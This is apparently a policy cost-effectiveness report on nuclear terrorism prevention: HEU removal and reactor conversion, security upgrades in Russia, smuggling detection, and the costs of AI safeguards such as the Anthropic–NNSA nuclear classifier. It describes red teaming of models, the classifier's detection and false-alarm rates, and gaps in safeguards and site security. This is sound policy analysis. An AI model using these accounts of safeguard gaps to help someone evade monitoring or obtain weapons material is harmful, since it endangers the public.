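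Venezuela's fuel was enriched to just above 20%, so the 13.5 kilograms contained about 2.7 kilograms of uranium-235. The same weight of the Idaho reactor's fresh fuel would contain 12.6 kilograms. Venezuela's fuel was also spent, which would have made it harder for a thief to move and use than fresh fuel. Removing it probably reduced the chance of a terrorist bomb by very little, although it cleared the country of HEU and NNSA called it a win for the world.

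Totals of kilograms removed can also leave out some of the best results. At the turn of the century, producers of the medical isotope molybdenum-99 used 40 to 50 kilograms of HEU a year. They now use none, according to *Minimizing Weapons-Usable Nuclear Material* (2026), an article by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a private American group. In 2004, GAO reported that large producers feared the cost of converting could be prohibitive. In 2012, governments promised to finish the conversion by 2015, and they missed that date too. The change ended regular shipments of weapons-grade uranium, but NNSA's count of material removed doesn't include the HEU that producers no longer use each year.

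No one knows how many thefts these removals and conversions have prevented. Removing HEU from a site lowers M, the chance that an attempt obtains material, by more if the site was an attractive target and if fewer of the groups that might have chosen it would succeed elsewhere.

### What a kilogram costs

For fiscal 2027, the Department of Energy requested $117.8 million for reactor conversion and uranium supply and $68.9 million for removal. The department plans to use the removal money to remove 15 kilograms of weapons-usable material from partner countries or confirm its disposition. That is about $4.6 million per kilogram, or about $115 million for the 25 kilograms in the IAEA's yardstick.

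That figure overstates the cost of moving a kilogram, because much of the money buys equipment and readiness. The $68.9 million covers repairs to the mobile uranium and plutonium facilities and an international exercise with them. It also covers sending the dilution system to Norway and developing a newer version for use in other countries. NNSA also plans to buy casks, a mobile crane and shipping containers so that it can remove spent fuel quickly in an emergency. The department expects to need only $49.6 million for removal in fiscal 2028, which suggests that about $19 million of the 2027 request is for temporary costs. At the 2028 level, removing 15 kilograms would cost $3.3 million per kilogram.

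Other work under the removal programme does not count towards the 15 kilograms. For instance, NNSA helps countries dismantle sensitive equipment at closed research reactors, and it sometimes takes back uranium that is not weapons-usable, such as the 1.7 metric tons of HALEU it finished transferring from Japan in May 2026. That was reportedly the largest international transfer in NNSA's history, according to Salem (2026), in *NNSA completes largest international HALEU shipment*.

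The $4.6 million also excludes some costs. A different Energy Department office took custody of the Venezuelan uranium and will oversee its processing, and host countries contribute staff and facilities.

The cost per kilogram is also unstable because the quantities are so small. The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2026 Congressional Justification* requested $61 million to deal with 20 kilograms, or about $3.1 million per kilogram. With the same budget, one additional site with 100 kilograms would have cut that figure to about $500,000, even if NNSA had worked no more efficiently.

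Two earlier removals cost much less per kilogram. In Project Sapphire in 1994, an American team packed about 600 kilograms of HEU at a plant in Kazakhstan and flew it to the United States. Kazakhstan received compensation usually put at roughly $25 million. In 2002, an international operation moved 48 kilograms of fresh, 80% enriched fuel from the Vinča institute near Belgrade to Russia. The Nuclear Threat Initiative provided $5 million to help the institute deal with its spent fuel and old reactor, work that the US government lacked the authority to pay for.

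| Removal | Quantity | Cost counted | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Sapphire, 1994 | About 600 kg | About $25 million in compensation | About $42,000 |
| Vinča, 2002 | 48 kg | $5 million in private money | About $104,000 |
| Fiscal 2026 request | 20 kg | $61 million, whole programme | $3.1 million |
| Fiscal 2027 request | 15 kg | $68.9 million, whole programme | $4.6 million |

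The costs in the table are not directly comparable. The top two rows cover payments that secured a deal and exclude most team and transport costs, while the bottom two cover an entire programme for a year. Even doubled to account for inflation, the old figures are less than a twentieth of the 2027 figure. Most of that gap probably comes from shipment size and what the budgets include, so it does not show that NNSA has become twenty times less efficient.

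The $4.6 million is an average, and the next removal could cost far more or less. NNSA already has trained crews, mobile facilities and shipping experience, so if a country agreed to give up its HEU, the extra cost would be mainly packaging, transport and whatever the country wanted in return. More money cannot buy a removal unless a country agrees to one. Vinča is the strongest example in favor of outside funding, because a willing country was waiting for a fairly small sum that the government could not provide.

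The average cost of a conversion is also misleading. NNSA's count rose from 109 facilities to 111 during fiscal 2025, when Congress provided $143.2 million for conversion and uranium supply. That works out to about $72 million per facility, but the programme also dilutes surplus American HEU, recovers uranium scrap for advanced reactors and advises on the design of new ones. The 2027 request includes up to 1.5 metric tons of HALEU for American companies, which may be useful but does little to stop theft abroad.

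Much of the rest goes to six high-performance reactors in the United States. In its 2026 request, the administration proposed ending their conversion, a cut it put at $79.8 million, more than half of the conversion budget. Congress kept the project going. The reactors use some of the most dangerous civilian fuel in the world, but they are under American guard and converting them is still years away, so their conversion is a slow way to reduce the risk of theft. It may do more good as an example to other countries, since the National Academies argue that American use of HEU weakens the country's case when it asks others to give theirs up.

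### Are the easy sites gone?

The pace of removals has fallen sharply. NNSA's total since 1996 is 7,350 kilograms, or about 245 kilograms a year, and the 2027 target is 6% of that average. The National Academies list 20 countries and territories that cleared out their weapons-usable material between 2009 and 2018. After Nigeria in 2018, the next country to do so was Venezuela in 2026.

Conversions have slowed too. By 2016, the National Academies had counted more than 26 conversions or shutdowns since 2009, or about four a year (Dalton, 2016, *HEU ‘Minimisation Programme’ Is Needed On Worldwide Scale, Says Report*). NNSA added two in fiscal 2025 and planned only one for fiscal 2026.

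The remaining facilities are also in places where conversion is more difficult. The National Academies count about 85 still operating with HEU, of which 56, about two thirds, are in Russia. The United States has little prospect of funding conversions there while relations remain poor. Some of the other 29 are high-performance reactors waiting for the new fuel.

This evidence fits the usual pattern of diminishing returns, but the slowdown may also have come from a loss of political attention. From 2010 to 2016, national leaders met at four Nuclear Security Summits, which gave them an occasion to announce HEU removals. The National Academies date the slowdown from the end of those summits. If the loss of attention is a large part of the cause, the next removals need not be expensive and are limited mainly by how much time senior officials give them.

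According to the National Academies, hundreds of kilograms of excess HEU could be eliminated in several countries, including South Africa and Belarus. An agreement with one of them could remove more material than the 2027 target would in ten years. The National Academies describe the obstacles as political, economic and technical, and think strong American leadership could overcome them. Venezuela gives some support to that view, since its HEU was removed quickly once the politics changed. But the politics changed because its president was ousted by force, so Venezuela is a poor model for a diplomatic campaign.

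No one has a complete list of the remaining HEU. NTI counts 24 countries with weapons-usable material and notes that Venezuela was not publicly known to have any. More than 20 countries promised in 2016 to report their civilian HEU, but the National Academies found that only two had published their quantities. Some cheap opportunities to remove HEU may still exist in places that outside funders have not considered.

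### What permanence is worth

Guards and sensors protect a site only while they work and someone pays for them. Removing the HEU protects the site without further spending, and the owner no longer has to pay for the heavy security that weapons-usable material requires. The National Academies expect smaller stocks to bring long-term savings on security. Most of these savings go to the country that gives up the material, which is one reason a government might agree to a removal without a large payment.

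The benefit of removing HEU also lasts if conditions at the site get worse. Ukraine gave up the last of its HEU in 2012. NTI points out that if the material were still there, it could have been caught in the fighting since Russia's invasion. A guard force that was adequate in 2012 might not have been in 2022, and hardly anyone budgeting in 2012 would have included the cost of protecting a laboratory in a war zone. Cost-per-kilogram figures leave out this insurance value.

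The gains from removing HEU and converting reactors are not always permanent. HEU moved to another country remains a risk until a plant dilutes it, although the new site is usually much better guarded. A government can also start using HEU again. The US Department of Energy has funded the Molten Chloride Reactor Experiment in Idaho, which the National Academies describe as the first new civilian activity using HEU anywhere in more than ten years. The department did not formally review how the project would affect nonproliferation.

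If the benefit lasts indefinitely, spending $68.9 million once is equivalent to spending about $3.4 million a year at a 5% rate, using the same method as for the $500 million purchase earlier. To break even, the spending would have to reduce the risk by 0.003% if the expected loss is $117 billion a year, as Bunn estimates, or by 0.11% in his optimistic case, where the expected loss is $3.1 billion a year. If the yearly probability of an attack were one in a million, it would have to eliminate 86% of the risk.

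Suppose a site accounts for 1% of the world's chance of a successful theft, and half of this risk shifts to other sites once the HEU is gone. Removing the material would cut M by 0.5%, more than four times the break-even reduction in Bunn's optimistic case. Removing several hundred kilograms of fresh HEU from a site with weak security could plausibly achieve that. Removing a few kilograms of spent fuel from a disused reactor would probably achieve much less, and could cost about the same.

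## What do better guarding, accounting and smuggling detection buy?

Most of the world's weapons-usable material will stay where it is for years because it is in weapons or naval fuel, or belongs to governments that want to keep it. Better locks, guards and records can make that material harder to steal. They cost far less per kilogram than removal, but they need money every year, and nobody can count the thefts they prevent.

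### What an upgrade contains

The best-documented upgrades are those the US Energy Department has paid for in Russia and other countries since 1993. GAO described the work in 2007. In the first phase, which took six to twelve months, crews bricked up windows, sealed containers and fitted stronger doors and locks, and managers barred anyone from handling nuclear material alone. In the second phase, which usually took another 18 to 24 months, crews added motion sensors, cameras, a central alarm station and a computerised inventory.

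The quick first phase works mainly against outsiders. Most of the protection against insiders, such as the inventory and barcoded containers, came later, even though NNSA considered insider theft the greatest threat in Russia. Insiders can be senior officials. Bunn (2008), in his US Senate testimony *The Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, described President Putin's 2006 dismissal of a general in the interior ministry section that guarded Russia's closed nuclear cities. According to the Russian state newspaper, the general had been giving out passes that let people enter and leave unchecked.

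An inventory reveals a slow theft only if the loss is larger than the measurement error. Suppose a plant processes 1,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%. A thief could take 8 kilograms, enough for a bomb, and the loss would be smaller than the 10-kilogram error. Old records cause a similar problem. The United States lists about two tons of its own plutonium as "material unaccounted for", enough for hundreds of bombs. The records alone cannot rule out a theft, though the gap does not mean that one happened.

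### How specialists judge a site

Planners start from a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers a site must be able to defeat. Specialists then look for weaknesses such attackers could use, and mock attackers test the defences in exercises. A site can fall below standard even when its defences still work as designed, because the threat has grown. In 2001, GAO noted that the American-funded systems in Russia were less stringent than those in the United States and were meant to stop single employees or small groups of criminals. By 2005, after a series of terrorist attacks in Russia, the Energy Department was studying whether the upgraded sites could withstand larger groups. One response was to move guards closer to the material.

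Security exercises come closest to measuring a thief's chances at a particular site. *Revitalizing Nuclear Security in an Era of Uncertainty*, a 2019 report from Harvard's Belfer Center, found that assessments and tests were still revealing important weaknesses in the United States and elsewhere. But an exercise covers only the kinds of attack its planners thought of, and governments have good reason to keep the details secret.

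The chance that a thief would succeed is only part of a site's risk, which depends on the quantity and quality of the material, the security around it and the local threat. An upgrade improves only the security, whereas removal eliminates the material and dilution lowers its quality. The same alarm system therefore reduces risk much more in a building with 100 kilograms of fresh HEU and armed groups nearby than in one with a kilogram of spent fuel in a peaceful town.

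Two decades ago, Issues in Science and Technology applied these factors and named three main concerns. Russia had huge stocks of high-quality material, middling security and a high threat. Research reactors had less material but often very weak security. Pakistan's stock was small and heavily guarded, but it faced both armed groups and insiders with extremist sympathies. More guards may help least in Pakistan. Bunn pointed out that serving officers working with al Qaeda had twice nearly assassinated its president, which made it hard to trust the officers guarding the weapons.

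Bunn, Roth and Tobey (2019), in *Securing Nuclear Weapons and Materials Worldwide*, would also consider how willing a country is to cooperate. A funder may reduce the risk more at a moderately dangerous site that welcomes help than at a very dangerous one that refuses it.

### Known thefts and one break-in

The IAEA lists 18 incidents involving HEU or plutonium from 1993 to 2006 that governments had confirmed. According to Bunn, three look like accidental losses. The list also leaves out some thefts, including some where courts convicted the thieves but the government never confirmed the incident to the IAEA. In one of the last cases before Bunn testified, police in Georgia arrested a Russian citizen in February 2006 with about 100 grams of uranium enriched to 89%. He claimed to have kilograms more for sale.

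Most seizures resulted from conspirators informing on each other or from good police and intelligence work. Hardly any happened because an owner had noticed a loss. The Belfer Center warned in 2019 that although seizures had stopped after 2011, public information about the earlier cases gives little confidence that the security gaps that let material out have been fixed.

Even if thefts have become rarer, better equipment may not be the only reason. Russia's economy recovered during the same years, and its nuclear workers began to receive a living wage on time. Both changes would have reduced the temptation to steal even without American cameras.

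Real attacks on sites with bomb material are rare, so the 2007 raid at Pelindaba in South Africa is unusually informative. The site held hundreds of kilograms of weapon-grade HEU when two armed teams attacked it on the night of November 8. Guards chased one team away, but the other team of four men got through the perimeter without setting off an alarm. They went to the emergency control centre and shot a worker, who then raised the first alarm. The team spent 45 minutes inside the perimeter without meeting any guards and left through the hole they had cut in the fence. The police later arrested three people but soon released them without charge.

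Nobody has established that the attackers wanted the HEU. In Bunn's account, they went to the control centre, not the HEU store, so the raid showed failures at the perimeter and in the guards' response but did not test the store itself. Bunn proposed that every site with such material should at least be able to defeat two small, well-armed teams that might have inside help. South Africa had earlier turned down American offers to remove the HEU or improve its security, so lack of money does not explain why Pelindaba was vulnerable.

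### What the money bought in Russia

By the end of fiscal 2006, the Energy Department had spent about $1.3 billion protecting nuclear material, mostly in Russia. It reported 175 buildings as "secured". About $816 million went directly to site upgrades, and most of the rest paid for related work in Russia, such as secure trucks, equipment for guards and moving material into fewer buildings. The department also worked on sites that held complete warheads. The averages below come from published GAO figures.

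| Energy Department work to fiscal 2006 | Spending | Number reported as secured | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings with nuclear material in Russia | $684.7 million | 160 | $4.3 million |
| Buildings with nuclear material elsewhere | $131.5 million | 15 | $8.8 million |
| Warhead sites in Russia | $374 million | 50 | $7.5 million |

The Defense Department upgraded another 12 warhead sites at a much higher average cost, perhaps $35 million each excluding transport security. Nine of the 12 were permanent storage sites, whereas 42 of the Energy Department's 50 were temporary ones, such as rail transfer points. The Defense Department's total also included training and a warhead inventory system.

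The 175 buildings held about 300 tons of weapons-usable material, so the whole $1.3 billion comes to about $4,300 per kilogram. That is roughly a thousandth of the $4.6 million per kilogram in the 2027 removal budget, partly because a few Russian buildings hold enormous stocks. Protecting a ton in one room costs little more than protecting 25 kilograms there, and in Bunn's model protecting the larger amount prevents few additional attacks. It is therefore more useful to compare by building or site than by weight.

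The department's count of secured buildings was also generous, because it included 51 buildings that had received only the first phase of work. Officials acknowledged that this phase fell short of their goals for most buildings. At the end of fiscal 2004, the department had completed both phases at about 70% of the sites in the former Soviet Union, but those sites held only about 26% of the material.

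The United States could not secure much of the remainder. The department believed that two Russian weapons plants held hundreds of tons of material. Russia refused access to them, even after the United States showed senior Russian officials its own warhead assembly plant in Texas. Russia also declined help that required no access, so a larger American budget would not have protected the two plants.

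### Did the upgrades last?

The US Energy Department finished its upgrades at one Russian facility in 1998, but had made no specific plans for keeping the system running. Russia then kept the department's staff out from 1999 to 2002. When they returned, the equipment was in severe disrepair, and the department had to spend about $800,000 to repair it.

The department later planned to spend $437.8 million on upkeep between fiscal 2007 and 2013, more than four times the $98 million it still needed to finish installing the upgrades. If all the upkeep money had gone to the programme's 210 buildings, each would have received about $300,000 a year. The true figure was probably lower, because the department also planned to support warhead sites.

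A 2020 GAO review compared two sets of ratings for 25 Russian sites, one that GAO had reported in 2010 and another mostly from 2012 to 2014. American project teams had rated how well each site could sustain its security, including training, maintenance and testing. The number of high ratings rose by about half and the number of low ratings fell by about half, though many sites still had low scores in some areas. This is evidence of progress, but the raters belonged to the programme they were rating, and they did not assess how well a site could stop a thief.

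Cooperation ended in late 2014, before the programme had finished. The projects that lapsed included a $1 million plan to move one site's guards closer to the material and a $300,000 software update. Some of the early cameras and monitoring equipment were already obsolete. Outside experts told GAO that Russian sites had probably kept up their defences against outsiders but were unlikely to be protecting well enough against insiders. The experts had no recent inspections to rely on, because few Americans have visited the sites since 2014.

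Upkeep greatly affects an upgrade's long-run cost. If the average Russian building cost $4.3 million to upgrade and $300,000 of upkeep a year preserves its protection indefinitely, the upgrade and upkeep together cost the equivalent of about $510,000 a year at a 5% interest rate. If nobody maintains the equipment and it has to be replaced every five years, the equivalent is about $990,000 a year, and the protection gets worse as each set ages.

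The same figures can be used to compare upgrading a building's security with removing its material. Suppose a building accounts for 0.1% of the world's chance of a successful theft. If an upgrade halves the danger there and half of the prevented risk moves to other sites, M, the chance that an attempt obtains material, falls by 0.025%. Removing the material would eliminate the danger at the building and, with the same shift, cut M by 0.05%. Removal would be the better buy at any price up to about $20 million, because it has twice the benefit and needs no upkeep. The upgrade would still be worth its cost in Bunn's optimistic case, where spending $510,000 a year breaks even if it cuts M by 0.017%. These costs are in dollars of about twenty years ago, and both would be higher now.

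### What the index measures

NTI's Nuclear Security Index scores countries on how they protect nuclear material and facilities. The latest edition, NTI (2026), appeared in September. On the index's website, NTI says its main finding is that the countries with the most responsibility for nuclear security are retreating as the risks grow, while some other countries are doing more. For the previous edition, in 2023, NTI reported that the median score of countries with weapons-usable material had fallen by 2.5 points, the first fall in the index's history. Eight countries, including Russia, India, France and Britain, had added to their stocks.

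The index relies on public information, so it can show whether a country has an independent regulator or has passed the laws a treaty requires, but not whether guards at a particular site are alert. The scores also include political stability, corruption and armed conflict (NTI, 2026), so a country's score can fall when nothing has changed at its nuclear sites. NTI also revises the scoring for each edition, so comparisons over time need care.

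Good laws probably improve security. Bunn told the Senate that most nuclear managers invest in expensive protection only when their government requires it. But nobody has shown how much a 2.5-point change in a country's score would affect a thief's chances of success, so the index cannot give a value for m, the proportional cut in M.

Expert judgement is good evidence that security improved, but it helps much less in estimating how many thefts the improvement prevented. Roth (2024), in *Five Eras of Nuclear Terrorism*, calls the American programme in the former Soviet Union enormously successful and credits it with dramatic improvements at Russian facilities. Bunn said in 2008 that the difference at many sites was like night and day. Both know the subject well, but they also wrote together in 2019 to ask Congress for larger budgets.

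### Smuggling detection

The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation* budget for fiscal 2027 requests $136.5 million to detect and deter nuclear smuggling and $61.0 million for International Nuclear Security, the programme that helps other countries protect their sites. It also requests $193.1 million to secure radioactive sources against use in dirty bombs.

Smuggling detection has to reduce the risk by more than twice as much as site security does to be equally cost-effective. That will be difficult if smugglers can choose their route. At the end of fiscal 2004, for instance, working detectors covered only one of the 20 ports that ship most of the containers bound for the United States.

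How much smuggling detection a dollar buys depends heavily on the kind of detector. In the past, the programme mainly installed portal monitors, large fixed detectors that vehicles or people pass through at official crossings. But the Department of Energy now says that most interdictions happen during police investigations and targeted operations inside countries or between official crossings. Equipment for that work typically costs 20% as much to deploy as portal monitors and is cheaper to run. For the price of one portal deployment, the programme could equip five police operations. If each were half as likely as the portal monitors to stop a shipment, the programme could expect to stop two and a half times as many shipments for the same money.

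The number of interdictions may understate how much portal monitors help, since monitors can deter smugglers or push them onto slower routes where police are more likely to catch them. The department also credits its partners with intercepting hundreds of kilograms of nuclear material. But that total includes natural and low-enriched uranium, so it is weak evidence of how often detectors stop material that terrorists could use in a bomb.

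There is still a good case for some spending on detection. The United States can no longer upgrade sites in Russia, which has the world's largest stock of weapons-usable material, but it can work with countries on the routes out of Russia, such as Georgia, where the 2006 arrest took place. Most of the important seizures have come from the work of informers and detectives, so rewards for informers and undercover operations may be better value than either kind of detector.

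### What more money could do

Bunn, Roth and Tobey proposed raising the International Nuclear Security budget by $80 million a year. They would spend $20 million on each of four tasks: helping countries plan for the full range of attacks, protect against insiders, improve staff attitudes to security, and carry out vulnerability assessments and realistic tests. The money would pay mostly for workshops, training and expert reviews, because they expect the United States to act more as an adviser and persuade other countries to pay for their own fences and guards.

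Advice can be cheap and effective when staff misuse equipment they already have. Guards in Russia have patrolled with unloaded guns, and employees have propped open security doors for convenience. Correcting such habits costs much less than installing another set of sensors. But the four identical sums are a budget proposal, and Bunn and colleagues did not estimate how much each would reduce the risk.

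They also suggested giving the IAEA about $10 million a year for its security programmes, particularly the reviews in which foreign experts examine a country's nuclear security. More than 35 countries had promised to host such reviews periodically. If each hosted one every five years, the agency would need to run at least seven a year.

With the proposed increase, the International Nuclear Security budget would have been nearly $130 million in 2020. The $61.0 million request for 2027 is less than half of that and 29% below the $86.0 million Congress provided for 2026. The Energy Department says that some of the 2026 money will pay for work in 2027 and that the request covers all its planned priorities. Those priorities include helping American companies export reactors with good security and preventing sabotage at foreign power plants, neither of which does much to prevent theft of HEU or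 plutonium.

Some useful work would cost very little. *Fed Agencies Fail To Visit 11 Foreign Sites Hosting U.S. Nuclear Material* (Bradley and Tabirian, 2015) reported GAO's finding that American officials had gone more than 20 years without making a physical security visit to 11 foreign sites holding over 3,500 kilograms of U.S.-supplied HEU, enough for 140 bombs by the IAEA's measure. The Energy Department blamed political challenges, including access to key sites, and technical concerns. A visit by a few specialists costs far less than a $4.3 million upgrade and could show whether a site needs one, but the host government has to let them in.

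## What do refusals, classifiers and nuclear evaluations cost?

An AI company can restrict nuclear information without a foreign government's permission, but it needs its own government's help to know what to restrict, because much of the information that distinguishes dangerous answers from harmless ones is classified. Companies and taxpayers therefore share the cost of AI information controls, and neither the companies nor the US government has published a total.

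Companies pay to train refusals into their models, to build and run classifiers, and to review the conversations that classifiers flag. Evaluations also need nuclear weapons experts, who mostly work for governments. Users lose useful answers when a control blocks a harmless question.

### The Anthropic–NNSA classifier

The best-documented project is a partnership between NNSA and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It began in April 2024 with red teaming, in which experts try to make a system misbehave. In a top secret computing environment, NNSA staff tested whether people could use Claude 3 Sonnet for purposes such as developing weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). They later tested the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot due to run until February 2025. Neither partner has published the results.

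After a year of testing, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation is about developing weapons and not about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains that NNSA prepared the list at a classification level that let the company's staff use it. Anthropic then used the list to build a classifier that can label conversations as they happen.

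NNSA had to keep its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy, so they tested the classifier on invented conversations. Anthropic generated more than 300 test prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, and NNSA confirmed whether the classifier had labelled them correctly. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and they repeated the process. Anthropic found the differences between a security agency and a private business harder to overcome than the technical problems, which suggests that the main expense was skilled people's time.

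In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. It labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful. If there were exactly 300 prompts, the classifier missed about 11 of 219 harmful ones and passed all 81 harmless ones.

Passing all 81 is a good result, but the sample is small. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.6% of harmless conversations would have a 1 in 20 chance of flagging none of the 81. Real users' conversations are overwhelmingly harmless, so even a low false-alarm rate can create a lot of work. At 3.6%, a million harmless nuclear conversations would produce 36,000 false alarms. Reviewing them for five minutes each would take 3,000 hours and cost about $300,000 at $100 an hour.

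Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that by August 2025 Anthropic was running the classifier on a limited amount of Claude traffic. The company has not published the share. In live use, the classifier wrongly flagged conversations about nuclear weapons that concerned recent events in the Middle East. A second system, which summarises groups of flagged conversations, identified these as harmless, so software can do some of the reviewing. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red teamers, who did not know it was running. Those prompts were deliberately concerning, so they were probably easier to catch than prompts from a terrorist posing as a student.

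Anthropic said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar classifiers with NNSA. A second company could then skip much of the initial work but would still have to adapt the classifier to its own models and users.

The partnership may not have lasted. By early March 2026, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Salem (2026) pointed out in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the nuclear classifier was among the joint projects. Finley (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* that, in June, a US official said intelligence agencies had used the model in tests to look for weaknesses in government computer systems. Those tests concerned computer security, so they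 are not evidence that the nuclear work resumed. Anthropic can run the existing classifier without NNSA, but it would struggle to check whether newer models have dangerous knowledge that the original indicators do not cover.

### What other developers test

Developers' main safety documents in 2026 concentrate on dangers other than nuclear risk. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates the company's models as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and lower in AI self-improvement. Nuclear risk is not among these ratings. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, leads with cybersecurity because no earlier OpenAI model had reached the "Critical" level in that category.

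OpenAI may still test its models for nuclear risk without reporting it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers chemical and biological weapons evaluations but also has no nuclear section, although Anthropic has the best-known nuclear programme of any developer. Nuclear results may be classified, or a developer may test only some models. A general safety report is therefore weak evidence of whether a company tests for nuclear risk, and even weaker evidence of how much it spends.

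There is less doubt about controlled trials, an expensive kind of test that measures uplift by giving one group of people an AI model and another group only ordinary sources. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and credited Anthropic with one such trial, on acquiring biological weapons. It listed none for Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. If most developers had no published trial even in biology, they probably weren't running large nuclear ones, though practice may have changed since July 2025.

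The US government's new testing arrangements have not filled the gap. An executive order in June 2026 set up voluntary vetting of the most advanced models for up to a month before release. The tests that the administration finalized in August measure hacking ability, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026).

The ATOMIC Act, a bill in Congress, would create a national programme in which Energy Department laboratories routinely test advanced AI models for problems such as generating sensitive nuclear information or bypassing safeguards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). It would cover developers that had invested $2 billion in AI over the previous five years or had used an enormous amount of computing power in training. Deseret News (2026) named OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta as likely to meet the computing threshold,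 but gave no estimate of the programme's cost.

Limiting the tests to a few companies keeps the programme small. Andrew Caprio, an aide to Representative Maloy, argued that testing the largest developers would effectively test smaller ones too, because many smaller companies train their models on the answers of existing ones. A model trained this way may pick up some of the original's knowledge, so tests of the original could give some idea of what the smaller company's model can do. But that model doesn't come with the original developer's classifiers and may not refuse the same requests, so somebody would still have to test its safeguards separately.

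### What the US government spends

NNSA does its work on AI and weapons of mass destruction mainly through its Nuclear Threat Science programme. The Department of Energy wants to raise the programme's budget by 35%, from $148.0 million in fiscal 2026 to $200.1 million in fiscal 2027. It plans further rises of about 2% a year, to $216.6 million in 2031.

The department does not state how much of that money goes to AI, but most of it probably funds other work. The programme studies improvised nuclear devices, dirty bombs and stolen weapons, runs experiments on nuclear materials and explosives, and assesses the risks of new reactors. It also exchanges classified work with Britain and France. The proposed increase would pay for faster reviews of civilian nuclear technology, more forecasting of foreign threats and more analysis of how AI tools could help adversaries.

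The Department of Energy's *Crosscuts* puts AI spending across all of NNSA's nonproliferation programmes at $51.5 million in 2026 and $52.4 million in the 2027 request. This is a rough upper limit on what those programmes spend on testing whether a chatbot could help a terrorist, since some of the money pays for using AI to detect foreign weapons programmes. Even if all of it went to Nuclear Threat Science, it would be about a quarter of that programme's budget.

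The total for AI rises by $0.9 million, while Nuclear Threat Science rises by $52.1 million. Unless NNSA is sharply cutting AI work in its other nonproliferation programmes, very little of the $52.1 million can be for AI. This limit is not exact, because the department defines the total as money for developing and using AI, which might exclude some work on the dangers of other people's AI. Still, neither the $52.1 million increase nor the full $200.1 million is a sound estimate of what nuclear evaluations cost.

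NNSA has also received one-off money for computing. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure* describes a $28.4 million investment in three projects: mapping wildfires, assessing radiological accidents, and building and testing AI models for nuclear security. The fund does not publish each project's share. If the AI project received a third, that would be about $9.5 million, or $1.9 million a year if the equipment lasts five years.

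Companies might have to pay for some government help. According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 3117*, outside organisations can use NNSA's resources for a lasting national security AI programme only if they cover the full cost and do not interfere with nuclear security work. This rule may not apply when NNSA tests a company's model for the agency's own purposes. Charging companies instead of taxpayers would not reduce the cost of the experts' time.

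### Why the nuclear part costs little extra

A developer that already guards against biological, chemical and cyber misuse has paid for most of what it needs to guard against nuclear misuse. For chemical and biological risks, Anthropic uses real-time classifiers, controls on who can get exemptions, rewards for people who report weaknesses, intelligence on attackers, and rapid responses to new ways around the safeguards, and it protects the model's parameters from theft. Most of these measures would cost about the same if they also covered nuclear weapons. Training the model to refuse nuclear requests would also add little cost, because the developer can include nuclear examples in safety training it would carry out anyway.

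Classifiers use computing power for every conversation they cover. The computing needed to process a given amount of text rises roughly in proportion to the number of parameters in a model. A classifier with a hundredth of the main model's parameters would therefore add about 1% to the computing bill, and one with a quarter of the parameters would add about 25%.

Suppose a developer spends $5 billion a year on running its models. Screening every conversation would cost between $50 million and $1.25 billion a year, depending on the size of the classifier. But if a classifier already screens every conversation for biological, chemical and cyber misuse, training it to detect nuclear misuse too adds almost nothing to the running cost. Running a separate nuclear classifier of the smaller size on a tenth of conversations would add $5 million a year.

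Dropping nuclear misuse from the list of four dangers would not save a quarter of the whole system's cost (between $12.5 million and $313 million), so that share should not count in a decision about where to spend the next dollar. A company with no classifiers would have to pay the full cost, but it would also get protection against the other three dangers.

Evaluations are harder to share between fields because a virologist cannot judge whether an answer about nuclear weapons is accurate. A nuclear expert with the right clearance may need a version of the model installed on a secure computer. Testers often also need a version that does not refuse, because a refusal shows little about what information the model can provide.

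Small evaluations are still cheap. Anthropic's biological trial gave two groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days, with one group using Claude and the other using only basic internet resources. That is at most 40 person-days, or $80,000 assuming $2,000 per person-day, excluding trial design and grading.

Small trials give imprecise results. Suppose the true uplift is 20%, so that the share of people who succeed at a test task rises from 40% to 48%. A trial that only counted successes would need about 600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. At the same daily rate, 1,200 people would cost $4.8 million. Grading each person's work in detail would reduce the number needed. A large trial would also have to use harmless substitute tasks, because few governments would want hundreds of people practising the real one.

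Asking experts to rate a model is cheaper, but their ratings can differ widely. In Anthropic's September 2026 tests, two chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero, meaning it offered nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search.

### An estimate from the parts

Developers have not published how many people work on nuclear safeguards, what they pay outside experts, or how much computing power their nuclear classifiers use. NNSA has not published the cost of its tests. The estimate below therefore assumes values for all of these. It covers one large developer's costs for one year, plus government experts' time, and assumes that the developer already screens for other dangers.

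| Part | Low | High | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff | $1.0 million | $8.0 million | 2 people at $500,000 each; 8 people at $1 million each |
| Nuclear experts | $1.0 million | $5.0 million | 2 or 10 full-time experts at $500,000 each |
| Secure computing | $0.5 million | $3.0 million | Occasional tests; a permanent facility |
| Uplift trial | $0.1 million | $5.0 million | About 20 people; about 1,200 people |
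| Running the classifier | Close to zero | $5.0 million | Part of an existing classifier; a separate one on a tenth of conversations |
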